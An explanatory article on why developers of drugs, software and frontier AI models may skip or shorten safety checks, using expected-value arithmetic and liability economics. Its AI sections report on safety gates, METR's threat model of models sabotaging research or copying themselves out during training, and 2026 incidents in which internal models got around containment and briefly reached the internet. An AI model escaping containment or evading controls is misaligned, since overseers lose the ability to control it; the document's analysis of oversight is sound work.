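# Incentives to skip or shorten safety evaluations in AI development

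## Staged development, safety gates and what counts as skipping a check

Companies whose products could cause serious harm, such as drugs, large software services and advanced AI models, usually develop them in stages and run safety evaluations along the way. A safety evaluation, or check, is a test or review of whether a product could cause harm. Checks take time and money, and a bad result can delay a product or end it, so a developer that expects to profit from a release has a reason to skip the check or cut it short. Sometimes the developer has miscalculated the benefit, and sometimes it really does gain while other people bear the risk. Studying either case requires distinguishing a skipped check from one that somebody has sensibly made cheaper, which is difficult.

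A stage is a block of development work that ends in a decision to continue, change or stop. The usual argument for working in stages is financial. Stage-Gate, a widely used commercial method for managing new products, arranges the work so that each stage reduces uncertainty and costs more than the one before. A lecture in Syracuse University's *The Evolution of StageGate* compares this to buying a series of options, because the company pays for the next piece of information and keeps the right to abandon the project.

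That argument applies even to a harmless product. If the product is dangerous, there is a second reason to work in stages, which is that early tests expose few people while little is known about it. A staged process may not address both. Stage-Gate, for example, lists six criteria for judging a project, including strategic fit, market attractiveness and financial reward or risk. Harm to people outside the company counts only if someone treats it as a financial or technical risk, so a firm could follow the method faithfully without ever running a safety check.

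### Three pipelines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may go on sale. Its outline, *The Drug Development Process*, has developers start with preclinical work, meaning laboratory and animal tests that answer basic questions about safety. Trials in people follow in three phases, and FDA's *Step 3* gives their typical sizes. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects. Phase 2 gives it to up to several hundred patients for several months to two years, which adds safety data and helps researchers design the next trial. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It tests whether the drug works and yields most of the safety data, because smaller and shorter trials can miss effects that are rare or slow to appear.

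By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The figures include any drugs that moved on when they should not have. After phase 3, the agency reviews the data and approves or refuses the drug. Monitoring continues after an approved drug goes on sale.

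Software goes through a similar sequence much faster, in some companies many times a day. Colleagues review a change, an automated system builds the program and runs a set of tests, and the new version then goes to a small share of real users. Engineers call this last step canarying. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but because it receives only 5% of the traffic, just 1% of all requests fail. Engineers can then pause the release and restore the old version before the fault reaches the other users, whereas a drug company can't reverse a dose that a patient has already taken.

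A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer trains it, saving versions called checkpoints along the way, then lets employees use it inside the company, and then releases it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls these stages research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company now requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. Unlike an untested drug, which does nothing while stored in a freezer, a model may already be running code and using tools during training.

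### The parts of a gate

A gate is the decision point between two stages. It needs evidence from the developer, a rule for judging that evidence, and someone with the power to stop the work. These three elements differ across the three industries.

| Gate | Required evidence | Rule for judging it | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a drug in the US | Animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, the trial plan, any earlier human data | Listed grounds for a "clinical hold", such as unreasonable risk to participants or too little information about risk | The FDA, which has 30 days to review the application |
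| Wider rollout of a software release | Error rates and response times for the canary and for the rest of the service | The two sets of figures must stay close | An automatic rollback, or an engineer at the same company |
| Release of an OpenAI model | Automated evaluations, with expert testing and sometimes outside tests behind them | Performance levels that OpenAI sets beforehand, plus an overall judgement | OpenAI's leadership |

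The last row draws on two OpenAI documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the evidence and the rule. The *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers the power to stop. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee.

A review that lacks one of these parts may still look like a gate. Without required evidence it is only a meeting, without a rule the people in the room can settle on a standard after they have seen the result, and a reviewer who cannot stop the work can only give advice. The reviewers in the table also differ in their independence. The FDA earns nothing from a drug's sales, whereas the people who can halt a software rollout or an AI release work for the company that wants it out. Google has a special team of Launch Coordination Engineers anticipate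 what could go wrong in a big launch, which puts some distance between the builders and the reviewers, though all of them are Google employees.

### How a check loses force

Omission is the plainest case. Nobody runs the test, and an inspector who asks for the report finds none.

A shortened check is harder to spot than a skipped one. The developer runs the right test, but with too little time, access or effort to detect the problem it is meant to find. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of turning up at least one case, while a trial of 300 has about a 26% chance. Either trial may report "no cases observed", and that line alone doesn't show whether the trial was large enough. A physician's essay, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, applies this arithmetic to AI. A developer would need roughly 3,000 independent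 attempts to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 teams of a given kind could draw a dangerous capability out of a model. The essay found that assessments typically relied on teams of three to ten experts. In software, Google warns that stopping a canary after a handful of queries tells developers little of use when users' queries vary a lot.

A developer can also weaken a check without shortening it, by dropping some of the tests or by testing something other than the product. If evaluators examine an early checkpoint and training then continues for another month, their report may describe the checkpoint accurately but be a poor guide to the model that customers get. Similarly, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so an engineer who runs a canary at a quiet hour can get good results and miss those faults.

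Finally, someone can override a check by continuing the work even though the evidence is complete and bad. Not every override is an abuse, because rules that are too strict raise false alarms, and an engineer who shows that an alarm was false has added evidence. An override defeats the purpose of the gate when nobody addresses the bad result. Overrides also tend to leave a record of the failed test and the decision to proceed, so a developer who worries about later scrutiny has some reason to prefer a shortened test to a failed one.

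Cutting a check is suspect only if it lowers the chance of catching the harm the check is for. If one test catches only what another already catches, developers can drop it without losing any coverage. Dropping a test can even strengthen a gate. Google advises engineers to judge a canary on perhaps a dozen measures at most and to be wary of noisy ones such as processor usage, because operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. But anyone facing a deadline can call a test redundant, so the claim deserves more trust when the developer has shown it from past results before the deadline came into view.

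### Three hard cases

Some drug developers merge phases 2 and 3 into one trial under a single plan. This can be proper, since the FDA allows "wide latitude" in trial design. But when the trials are separate, the developer reads the phase 2 results, revises its questions and can consult the agency before designing phase 3, and only about a third of drugs get past that point. A merged trial keeps this gate if the plan states, before the first patient enrols, when someone will examine the interim data, which results would end the trial, and who has the authority to end it, which could be an independent safety monitoring board. Merging then does little more than remove the wait between trials. If the trial instead continues to its full size without that review, the developer has omitted a gate, even though every patient gets the same blood tests as before.

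A safety evaluation that takes days instead of months because it was automated may not have been cut short. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep up. The company kept expert "deep dives" to confirm that the automated tests measure the right things. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes reports of much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI, to which the company's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

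Whether a shorter automated test can replace expert testing depends on its predictive validity, meaning how closely its results track the property it is supposed to reveal, rather than on how many days it takes. If it flags the same dangerous models that the experts flagged, it usefully saves time, and the developer can run it more often. If nobody has made that comparison, the developer has replaced an established test with one whose validity is unknown. How short a test can be also depends on the harm. Some models now work on a single task for days or weeks, and a test that ends after an hour will miss problems that first appear on the third day.

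A model changing after its test is the most common of the three cases and probably the hardest. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that drug developers must repeat tests when a product or its intended use changes. AI developers have good reason to want a similar rule. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which further training on a few examples of harmful behaviour undid a model's safety training, for as little as 200 dollars. It also cites findings that giving an unchanged model extra tools can bring out dangerous capabilities.

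A full retest after every small adjustment would be more work than any evaluation team could handle. OpenAI takes a middle course. It may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have materially changed, and for models under EU law it revises its published risk report when the grounds for accepting those risks no longer hold. This is defensible, but the company that wants to release the update also decides whether the update is material. A fair reading of the definitions is that an old result covers a new version only if there is evidence that it carries over, and that without such evidence the new version has skipped the gate.

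### Harm before release

A safety gate protects people only if it comes before they are exposed to the danger, and for AI models a gate at public release may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before sale suits cars and toys because the main danger falls on the customer, whereas a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, so it was criticising a practice in which it took part.

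METR described several ways an AI model could cause harm. Thieves may steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use the model for their own purposes. Employees may misuse it in secret. The model itself may pursue unintended goals, even during training, by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Withdrawing a model from the public or ending its internal use ends the associated risk, but stored weights remain worth stealing even if all training stops. METR concluded that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and try to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. It still considered testing before release probably necessary.

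In early 2025 much of this was reasoning about what could happen, but by the autumn of 2026 there were cases, including two at OpenAI that a safety gate at public release would have come too late to catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model in limited internal use had got around the restrictions meant to contain it, in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. In September, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

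An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies typically placed evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but only the top level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical abilities in cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A gate before release can therefore stop work, but this one depended on preliminary evaluations of a model that already existed, which is why METR's call for forecasts matters.

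OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Two months later, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR and three other outside evaluators would get access to internal models and systems, with METR focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. That puts independent evidence much closer to where harm can start, but it can serve as a safety gate only if someone also has the power to stop the run.

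## How expected-value models put a price on a safety check

Developers have to decide which projects to fund long before they know which ones will work. Many start from an expected value, which is the payoff from success multiplied by its probability, minus the expected costs along the way. A safety check lowers this value by adding a cost and a chance that the project will end. But projects that pass the check are also more likely to be sound than untested ones. The standard formulas have no term for this benefit, so a model can show a large gain from removing a check whose benefit covers its cost.

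### The two formulas

The drug industry's usual method is risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV). Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, set out the formula before criticising it. For a drug with three stages ahead of it, the formula is:

rNPV = r × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ − (c₁ + c₂ × p₁ + c₃ × p₁ × p₂)

The reward after approval is r. Each p is a progression probability, the share of candidates that move on from a stage, and each c is the cost of that stage. The first part of the formula is the reward multiplied by the chance of getting through all three stages, and the bracket holds the expected costs. The company always pays for stage 1, pays for stage 2 only if the drug gets through stage 1, and pays for stage 3 only if it gets through both. All amounts are discounted, so money counts for less the longer the company has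 to wait for it.

*Valuing Pharmaceutical Assets* (Stasior, Machinist and Esposito, 2018), a guide from the consultancy Alacrita, describes how companies choose these numbers. An ordinary net present value (NPV) does not include probabilities, so investors account for possible failure with a high discount rate, which averaged about 40% a year for early projects in one survey. An rNPV accounts for that risk through its probabilities, and the discount rate is usually only 10 to 13%. Analysts generally start from historical success rates for the type of disease and then adjust them. For example, Johnson & Johnson used a 26% chance of success to value a psoriasis drug called COVA 322, although the historical rate for that field was 15.1%. Stasior and colleagues thought the likely reasons were that the drug acted on a proven target and that antibody-based products had a better record than most.

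Companies still use this method. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) describes them adjusting their cash flows this way and calls the probability of success a critical parameter in a programme's value.

Companies that make ordinary products have a close relative of rNPV called expected commercial value (ECV). Robert Cooper, who created the Stage-Gate method, described it with two colleagues after they had studied how 35 leading firms choose projects. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (1997), in *Portfolio Management in New Product Development*, found it at English China Clay, a materials producer. In words, the formula is:

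ECV = (future earnings × strategic importance × chance of commercial success − launch cost) × chance of technical success − development cost

Managers score each project's strategic importance from 1 to 3. The company pays the development cost whatever happens but pays the launch cost only if development succeeds, so the launch cost goes inside the bracket. English China Clay then divided each project's ECV by the capital it needed and funded the projects with the highest ratios first.

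Cooper and colleagues preferred ECV to multiplying a project's whole NPV by its chance of success, because that shortcut leaves out the money a company saves by stopping early. *Expected Commercial Value for New-Product Project Valuation When High Uncertainty Exists* (Cooper, 2023) repeats the point and warns that the shortcut can lead firms to kill innovative projects by mistake. The weakness of ECV is that the earnings and both probabilities are largely guesses early in a project. Cooper suggests getting them from a structured group forecast or from tables based on the characteristics of past projects.

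### Deleting a check from the model

Suppose a check costs 5 and passes 70% of candidates. The next stage costs 20 and passes 80% of the candidates that reach it, and a candidate that passes both earns 100. The chance of passing both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so the expected payoff is 56. The expected cost is 5 for the check plus 0.7 × 20 for the next stage, or 19, so the project is worth 56 − 19 = 37. ECV gives the same answer if the check counts as development, the next stage counts as the launch, and strategic importance is 1.

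Suppose someone deletes the check and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Every candidate then goes to the next stage, which still passes 80%, so the expected payoff rises to 80 and the cost is 20. The project's expected value is now 60, which is 23 more than with the check.

The mistake is to use the 80% success rate for unchecked candidates, when it applies only to those that have passed the check. Of 100 candidates, 70 pass the check and 56 of those succeed at the next stage. If the other 30 are defective and would all fail at the next stage, then without the check all 100 go forward and the same 56 succeed, a success rate of 56%. The true value without the check is 56 − 20, or 36, so skipping it loses 1.

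| Version of the project | Chance of the payoff | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check in place | 56% | 56 | 19 | 37 |
| Check deleted, next stage left at 80% | 80% | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Check deleted, next stage corrected to 56% | 56% | 56 | 20 | 36 |

The difference of 24 between 60 and 36 is payoff wrongly counted from defective candidates. Leaving the 80% unchanged means assuming that the candidates the check rejected were as good as the ones it passed. If they were, the check would be picking candidates at random, and removing it really would be worth 23.

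In this example, the check is useful because it stops the company from spending 20 on each of the 30 candidates that would have failed, which saves an average of 6 per candidate. This saving is the check's value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of before. It is slightly more than the check's price of 5. At a price of 7, the check would lose the company money, assuming the next stage catches every defect. A defect that no later stage detects is a separate problem, because the developer may collect the payoff while someone else is harmed.

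The saving also depends on the company acting on the result. If it pays for the check and then sends the failures forward anyway, it earns 56 and spends 25, which leaves 31, less than it would have made without the check. Cooper and colleagues heard many complaints of this kind. At one large consumer company, an internal audit found that few projects had faced a review that could have stopped them.

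Shortening a check produces a smaller version of the same error. Suppose the developer halves the check's cost to 2.5, and the shorter test catches only 15 of the 30 defective candidates, so 85% now pass. If the next stage's pass rate is left at 80%, the model's estimate of the project's value rises by 11.5 to 48.5. But the number of successes is still 56, so after costs of 19.5 the project is really worth 36.5, half a unit less than with the full check.

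For a check followed by one more stage, the apparent gain from deleting the check is its cost plus the product of the share of candidates it rejects and the modelled value of a candidate entering the next stage. Deleting a check therefore looks more attractive the more candidates it rejects, even if every rejection is correct. It also looks more attractive when the payoff is bigger. If managers give the project in the example the top score of 3 for strategic importance, its payoff in the ECV formula triples and the apparent gain from deleting the check grows from 23 to 71, although the true result is still a loss of 1.

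Drug trials reject far more than 30% of candidates, so the error can be much larger. Stasior and colleagues value a hypothetical drug that is about to enter phase 1. It has a 63.2% chance of passing phase 1, 30.7% for phase 2, 58.1% for phase 3 and 85.3% for registration, and once approved it would earn $100 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 11%, they value it at $11.9 million. Removing phase 2 from the calculation and changing nothing else raises the value to about $81 million.

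If every drug that phase 2 used to stop would fail in phase 3, the phase 3 success rate would drop from 58% to about 18%, and the value would return to roughly $12 million. The drug would still gain from reaching the market two years earlier, but the cost of the additional failed phase 3 trials would offset nearly all of that gain.

### Right and wrong decisions in one number

Mellnik and Scannell started from a different question, how much a better test is worth. They imagine two drug companies with similar chemicals and the same stages, costs and historical progression rates. One has invested in tools that make it unusually good at deciding which drugs to continue. An investor would presumably prefer that company, yet rNPV gives both the same value because its inputs are identical for the two.

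They trace this to two faults. First, a progression probability combines correct decisions to continue good candidates with incorrect decisions to continue bad ones. A stage that passes 60% of drugs might be choosing the right ones or choosing almost at random. Second, the formula doesn't connect one stage's probability to the next. Better screening at stage 1 should raise the success rate at stage 2, but p₁ and p₂ are separate inputs, so changing one doesn't change the other.

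Mellnik and Scannell illustrate the second fault with two phase 2 trials that have the same cost, length and patient population. The trial of drug A uses the field's conventional measure, which is noisy because many patients on a placebo also improve. The trial of drug B measures something closely tied to the cause of the disease, with no placebo effect. Both drugs may have the same chance of moving on to phase 3, but the company learns much more from a pass in drug B's trial. An analyst could raise B's phase 3 probability by hand, but Mellnik and Scannell point out that rNPV gives no guidance on how far to raise it.

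The value of the hypothetical drug in Stasior and colleagues' guide rises from $24.1 million at the start of phase 2 to $144.9 million at the start of phase 3. The formula produces this sixfold increase whether the phase 2 trial was excellent or barely informative, as long as 30.7% of drugs pass it.

Mellnik and Scannell's alternative keeps track of three quantities for each drug:

- the result that the company observes in a trial;
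- the true value of whatever the trial was measuring, which the company would see if the trial had no random error;
- the drug's underlying capacity for commercial and technical success.

The observed result varies around the true value, and it varies less when the trial is larger or less noisy. The true value is correlated with the drug's capacity for success. The model uses this correlation as the test's predictive validity, which ranges from zero if the true value is unrelated to success to one if it predicts success perfectly.

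The calculation starts with a range of beliefs about how good the drug might be. The drug passes a trial if its observed result is above a set threshold. After a pass, the model shifts the beliefs towards better drugs, and the shift is larger when the trial has higher predictive validity. The next stage starts from the updated beliefs, which links the stages in a way that rNPV does not.

Even with a single trial, the model separates the chance of passing from the value of a pass. In one set-up, the drug had a 39% chance of passing whatever the test's predictive validity. Raising the validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance that a drug which passed would make a positive return by 18% in relative terms, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased that chance by only 1.5%. The same gain in validity was therefore worth much more when the test was poor, although it would not have changed the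 pass rate in either case.

They then model four consecutive stages, with settings chosen to roughly match drug companies' pass rates. Predictive validity rises from 0.5 at the first stage to 0.8 at the last. The drug starts with about a 5% chance of commercial success, defined here as earning more than the company could have made from other investments.

| Stage | Share that pass | Share of passes that were mistakes by the stage's own standard | Chance that a surviving drug is a commercial success |
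|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 68.7% | 40.7% | 6.3% |
| Phase 1 | 54.0% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Phase 2 | 33.5% | 0.9% | 24.2% |
| Phase 3 and regulatory review | 61.1% | 0.2% | 38.4% |

An rNPV model would use only the first column of figures, so it would miss the mistaken passes shown in the second. Four in ten of the drugs that pass the preclinical stage do so by mistake. Phase 2 trials are very accurate by their own standard, with fewer than one pass in a hundred being a mistake, but they are a limited guide to commercial success, because only about a quarter of the drugs that pass would achieve it.

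When Mellnik and Scannell set the predictive validity of all four stages to zero and changed nothing else, drugs failed at the same rates as before, but a surviving drug's chance of commercial success stayed at about its initial 5% from stage to stage. The company pays for four stages and abandons more than nine in ten drugs, yet the remaining drugs are no more likely to succeed than the ones it abandoned. Given the same costs and rewards, rNPV would be the same for this programme as for the original.

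The model can also be used to price a test. If a better test raises the final chance of commercial success by one percentage point and the drug's market is worth $100, the improvement is worth $1. Improving an early test helped slightly more when a later test was good, even though a good later test can catch some of the early one's mistakes. Raising the first stage's validity from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the final chance of success by 7.6% when a later stage had a validity of 0.1, and by 8.6% when the later stage had a validity of 0.9. These results describe the quality of the surviving drugs and leave out any money saved by stopping bad ones sooner.

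These figures all depend on assumed settings. Mellnik and Scannell did not measure the predictive validity of real trials here, so the 38.4% illustrates how the model works and is not an estimate of how many approved drugs succeed.

Mellnik and Scannell use the model to explain why companies spend too little on better tests. Economists usually attribute this to patents, because a company can patent a new drug, but the knowledge behind a new test tends to spread to competitors. Mellnik and Scannell add a second cause, which they call "model specification bias". Investors with a risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV) model can easily value a drug but have no practical way to value the test that selects it, so they underinvest in the test.

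Their argument is about under-investment, and they do not claim that rNPV rewards a company for leaving out a stage. That conclusion comes from the arithmetic of the worked example, and it also assumes that whoever removes the stage leaves the probabilities for later stages unchanged. This is easy to do because those probabilities usually come from historical records of drugs that went through the earlier stages.

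Still, an analyst who cut all of phase 2 would probably notice that the old phase 3 success rate no longer applied. This is easier to miss when the cut is small. An analyst who shortens a toxicity review by two weeks will find no historical success rate for drugs reviewed that way, and will tend to keep the number already in the spreadsheet.

### Is expected value to blame?

The objection to rNPV applies to its fixed, unconnected probabilities, not to expected value itself. The correct answer in the worked example, 36, is also an expected value, and it is correct because the calculation changes the probability at the next stage when the check is removed. Some expected-value models do better than rNPV in this respect.

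A common suggestion is to include the value of being able to abandon a project. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Calculated Risk* reports the criticism that plain NPV ignores staged funding and the freedom to stop, and recommends decision trees, which lay out each stage and its possible outcomes. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the value of that freedom in drug development by comparing a company that commits to paying for every stage at the start with one that stops paying when a drug fails. If about 7% of drugs reach approval and late trials make up about 80% of the total cost, the second company avoids 93% of that 80%, saving roughly 74% of what the first would spend.

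The worked example has the same structure. Committing to both stages costs 25, while stopping after a failed check lowers the expected cost to 19. The option to abandon is therefore worth 6, which is also the check's value of information. A model that shows this figure next to the check's price of 5 at least counts some of the check's benefit.

But it doesn't fix the error. An rNPV already includes the saving because it weights each cost by the chance of reaching that stage, and Aryal and colleagues' formula has the same form. The option figure also counts only the costs a company avoids. If the check rejected 30% of candidates at random, the avoided cost would still be 6, but the company would lose 24 in payoffs. Counting the option supports a check only if someone has shown that the check rejects the right candidates.

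Simulation deals with this more directly. In *Comparing Oncology Clinical Programs by Use of Innovative Designs*, Parke, Marchenko and colleagues (2017) simulated programmes for developing a pancreatic cancer drug. They assigned each simulated drug a true effect on survival, with about an 80% chance of little or no effect. They generated phase 2 results from that true effect, used the results to decide whether to run phase 3 and how large to make it, and then generated the phase 3 outcome from the same true effect. A useless drug that passed phase 2 therefore remained useless in phase 3, without anyone having to lower its probability of success separately.

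In this kind of model a weaker check can cost the developer money. Parke and colleagues tried different phase 2 sizes in the simplest programme, which tested one drug and had no interim analyses:

| Patients in phase 2 | Expected value of the programme |
|---|---|
| 80 | $137 million |
| 120 | $152 million |
| 180 to 200 | $166 million |
| 280 | $144 million |
| 320 | $129 million |

In this model, cutting the phase 2 trial from 180 patients to 80 would save ten months of recruitment and about $10 million in direct costs. But the programme would lose $29 million in value, because the smaller trial would be worse at telling good drugs from bad ones and at showing how large phase 3 should be. Beyond 200 patients, the extra accuracy would be worth less than the time it took. A developer using this model would have a financial reason to run a phase 2 trial of a sensible size and to avoid a very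 large one.

Adding points at which the company could stop the trial also raised its expected value. With 200 patients in phase 2, a phase 3 trial with no interim analysis had an expected value of $166 million. One interim analysis raised that to $206 million, and four raised it to $222 million. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the trial could stop early for success as well as for failure. The most elaborate programme tested two drugs, reviewed the phase 2 data repeatedly and assigned more patients to the drug that was doing better. Its expected value was $271 million, against $167 million for the simplest programme, and its chance of success was 19.4%, against 11.4%. The programmes ranked in the same order when Parke and colleagues raised or lowered the expected peak revenue and the speed of phase 3 recruitment by 20%.

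A model that connects the stages can favour better checks, but Parke and colleagues found that it can also favour a lax threshold for moving to the next stage. The revenue from a successful drug was so much larger than the cost of phase 3 that the best-scoring programmes would start phase 3 even with a low chance of success. They called such programmes "reckless" and marked down any whose phase 3 trials succeeded less than half the time, a target they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. They did not simulate merging phases 2 and 3, but they expected that the revenue from the time saved would almost certainly exceed the extra cost of paying for phase 3 before the phase 2 results were in.

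The worked example has the same tendency once the check makes some mistakes. With a payoff of 100, skipping the check breaks even if one in 30 rejected candidates would have succeeded, and with a payoff of 1,000, one in 300 is enough. As the payoff grows, even a very accurate check becomes hard to justify by the money it saves, because wrongly rejecting a good candidate loses more money. This incentive exists even when the probabilities are right, so correcting the model would not remove it. Parke and colleagues' model also counted only survival and money, so a side effect that did not shorten patients' lives would have cost the simulated company nothing.

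## When a developer gains by skipping a check and others bear the harm

In the worked example, skipping the check cost the developer 1, because the next stage caught every defect and the developer paid for each late failure. But some defects get past every later stage. A side effect may take years to appear, or a product may hurt people who have no dealings with the company that sold it. In such cases, a developer whose model is entirely correct may do better without the check.

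### What a test result is worth

A test result is valuable if it can lead to a better decision. The standard definition compares the best that a decision-maker can expect when choosing after the result with the best it can expect when choosing before:

value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[u | a, s] − maxₐ E[u | a]

Here s is a possible result, a is an action such as continuing or stopping, and u is the payoff. The first term is the average payoff when the best action is chosen after seeing each result. The second is the average payoff of the best single action chosen without seeing a result.

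*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives three measures of the value of information. Schlaifer (1959) used the gain in expected money, which suits a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) used the gain in expected utility, which allows for a dislike of risk. Howard (1967) used the most that someone should pay for the information. All three give the same figure for a company that cares only about its average return.

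Not counting the cost of the check, the company's expected payoff in the worked example is 42 if it sees the result and 36 if it does not. The difference is the value of 6 found earlier.

If the company will continue whatever the result, both figures are 36, and a check that costs 5 is worth nothing. Stanford University's *Value-of-Information* states the general rule that information has no value if it will not change the decision. It also states that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off. This second rule depends on the decision-maker being able to ignore the result and on nobody else reacting to it, and both conditions may fail for a safety check.

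### A defect that no later stage catches

Suppose the next stage passes 80% of candidates whether or not they are defective. Defective products sell as well as sound ones, and each defective one released does harm H to outsiders, who cannot charge the developer for it. All other numbers stay the same.

Continuing with any candidate is now worth 60 to the developer. The project is still worth 37 with the check and 60 without it, but this time the 60 is correct. The developer gains 23 by skipping the check, of which 5 is the cost of the check and 18 is what the developer would have given up by abandoning profitable but defective candidates.

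Without the check, a defective product reaches the market with probability 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, so the expected harm is 0.24 × H. Skipping the check is a net loss to society when H is above about 96, because the expected harm then exceeds the developer's gain of 23.

| Harm from one defective product | Developer's value without the check | Society's value without the check | Society's value with the check |
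|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 48 | 37 |
| 96 | 60 | 37 | 37 |
| 250 | 60 | 0 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 60 | −180 | 37 |

When the harm is 50, the check costs more than it saves, so skipping it is efficient even though outsiders get hurt. When the harm is between 75 and 96, a company that cared about everyone would stop a candidate it knew to be defective, but would not pay 5 to find out whether a candidate is defective. When the harm is above 250, such a company would rather cancel the project than release an unchecked product. The developer's own figure is 60 in every row, so its accounts don't show which case it is in.

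Shortening the check works the same way on a smaller scale. A half-price check that catches half the defects raises the developer's value to 48.5 and leaves a 12% chance of harm. The threshold is again about 96.

The only benefit of a release that these figures include is the developer's profit. If customers gain 50 from each product beyond what they pay for it, the threshold rises by 50, to about 146. The extra benefit could be large for a drug that saves lives, so harm to outsiders does not by itself show that a developer should have tested more.

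### Why developers might test too little

The example simply assumes that outsiders bear the harm and that the developer never pays. To argue that real developers test too little, someone has to defend four premises:

1. The check can stop or delay a payoff.
2. The harm that it prevents falls mostly on people other than the developer.
3. Nobody charges the developer for the harm later.
4. Customers, staff and investors do not penalise the developer for omitting the check.

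If all four are true, the developer bears the cost of the check and gets little of the benefit. The developer can still gain by skipping the check if they are only partly true. With a harm of 1,000, the developer in the example gains by skipping if it expects to bear less than about 10% of the harm, whether through lawsuits, lost sales or anything else.

A safety check can stop or delay a developer's payoff, but it can also earn one. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that do not know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out. A company that gets a favorable result can publish it and sell more. A developer has even more reason to test when it needs evidence of safety before it may sell at all. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017)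 expect policymakers to decide when products such as self-driving cars are safe enough to release, whereas a software developer can often release whenever it likes. A check is therefore most likely to stop or delay a payoff where the developer can release without passing one. Where release requires a pass, the developer has a reason to test, but it wants a test that it will pass, which may not be the most accurate one.

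**The harm falls mostly on others.** Much of the harm from ordinary products falls on customers. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers subtract the harm they expect from what they are willing to pay, so the company loses sales even if nobody sues. This doesn't protect people outside the sale, such as a smoker's family, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, or a hospital attacked by someone using an AI model. Companies may also ignore these people when deciding how long to test. Morton and colleagues describe a rule for ending software tests that considers the cost of fixing bugs now or later, lost market position, and customer dissatisfaction. Harm to outsiders would count only if it affected one of these.

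Courts often make developers pay for harm afterwards, and under strict liability a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, and Kaplow and Shavell, in a separate paper that year, found that strict liability gives companies the socially correct incentive to learn about their risks. In the example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would skip the check only if H were below 96.

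Polinsky and Shavell point out that under negligence, a company that meets the legal standard of care pays nothing for whatever harm remains. A company's liability for harm after skipping a test therefore depends largely on whether a court would consider the omission careless. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) report in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that Shavell concluded the effect on testing depends on the details of the negligence rule. They also report that Kaplow and Shavell thought negligence could make companies investigate too much, because meeting the standard frees them from all liability.

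Even strict liability does little to deter a company that cannot pay. Suppose the developer in the example owns nothing but this project. After a release it has 80, the payoff of 100 minus the 20 it spent on the next stage, and a court can take no more than that. However large the harm, its expected bill is at most 0.24 × 80, or about 19, which is less than the 23 it gains by skipping the check. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, one of the topics in Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2008).

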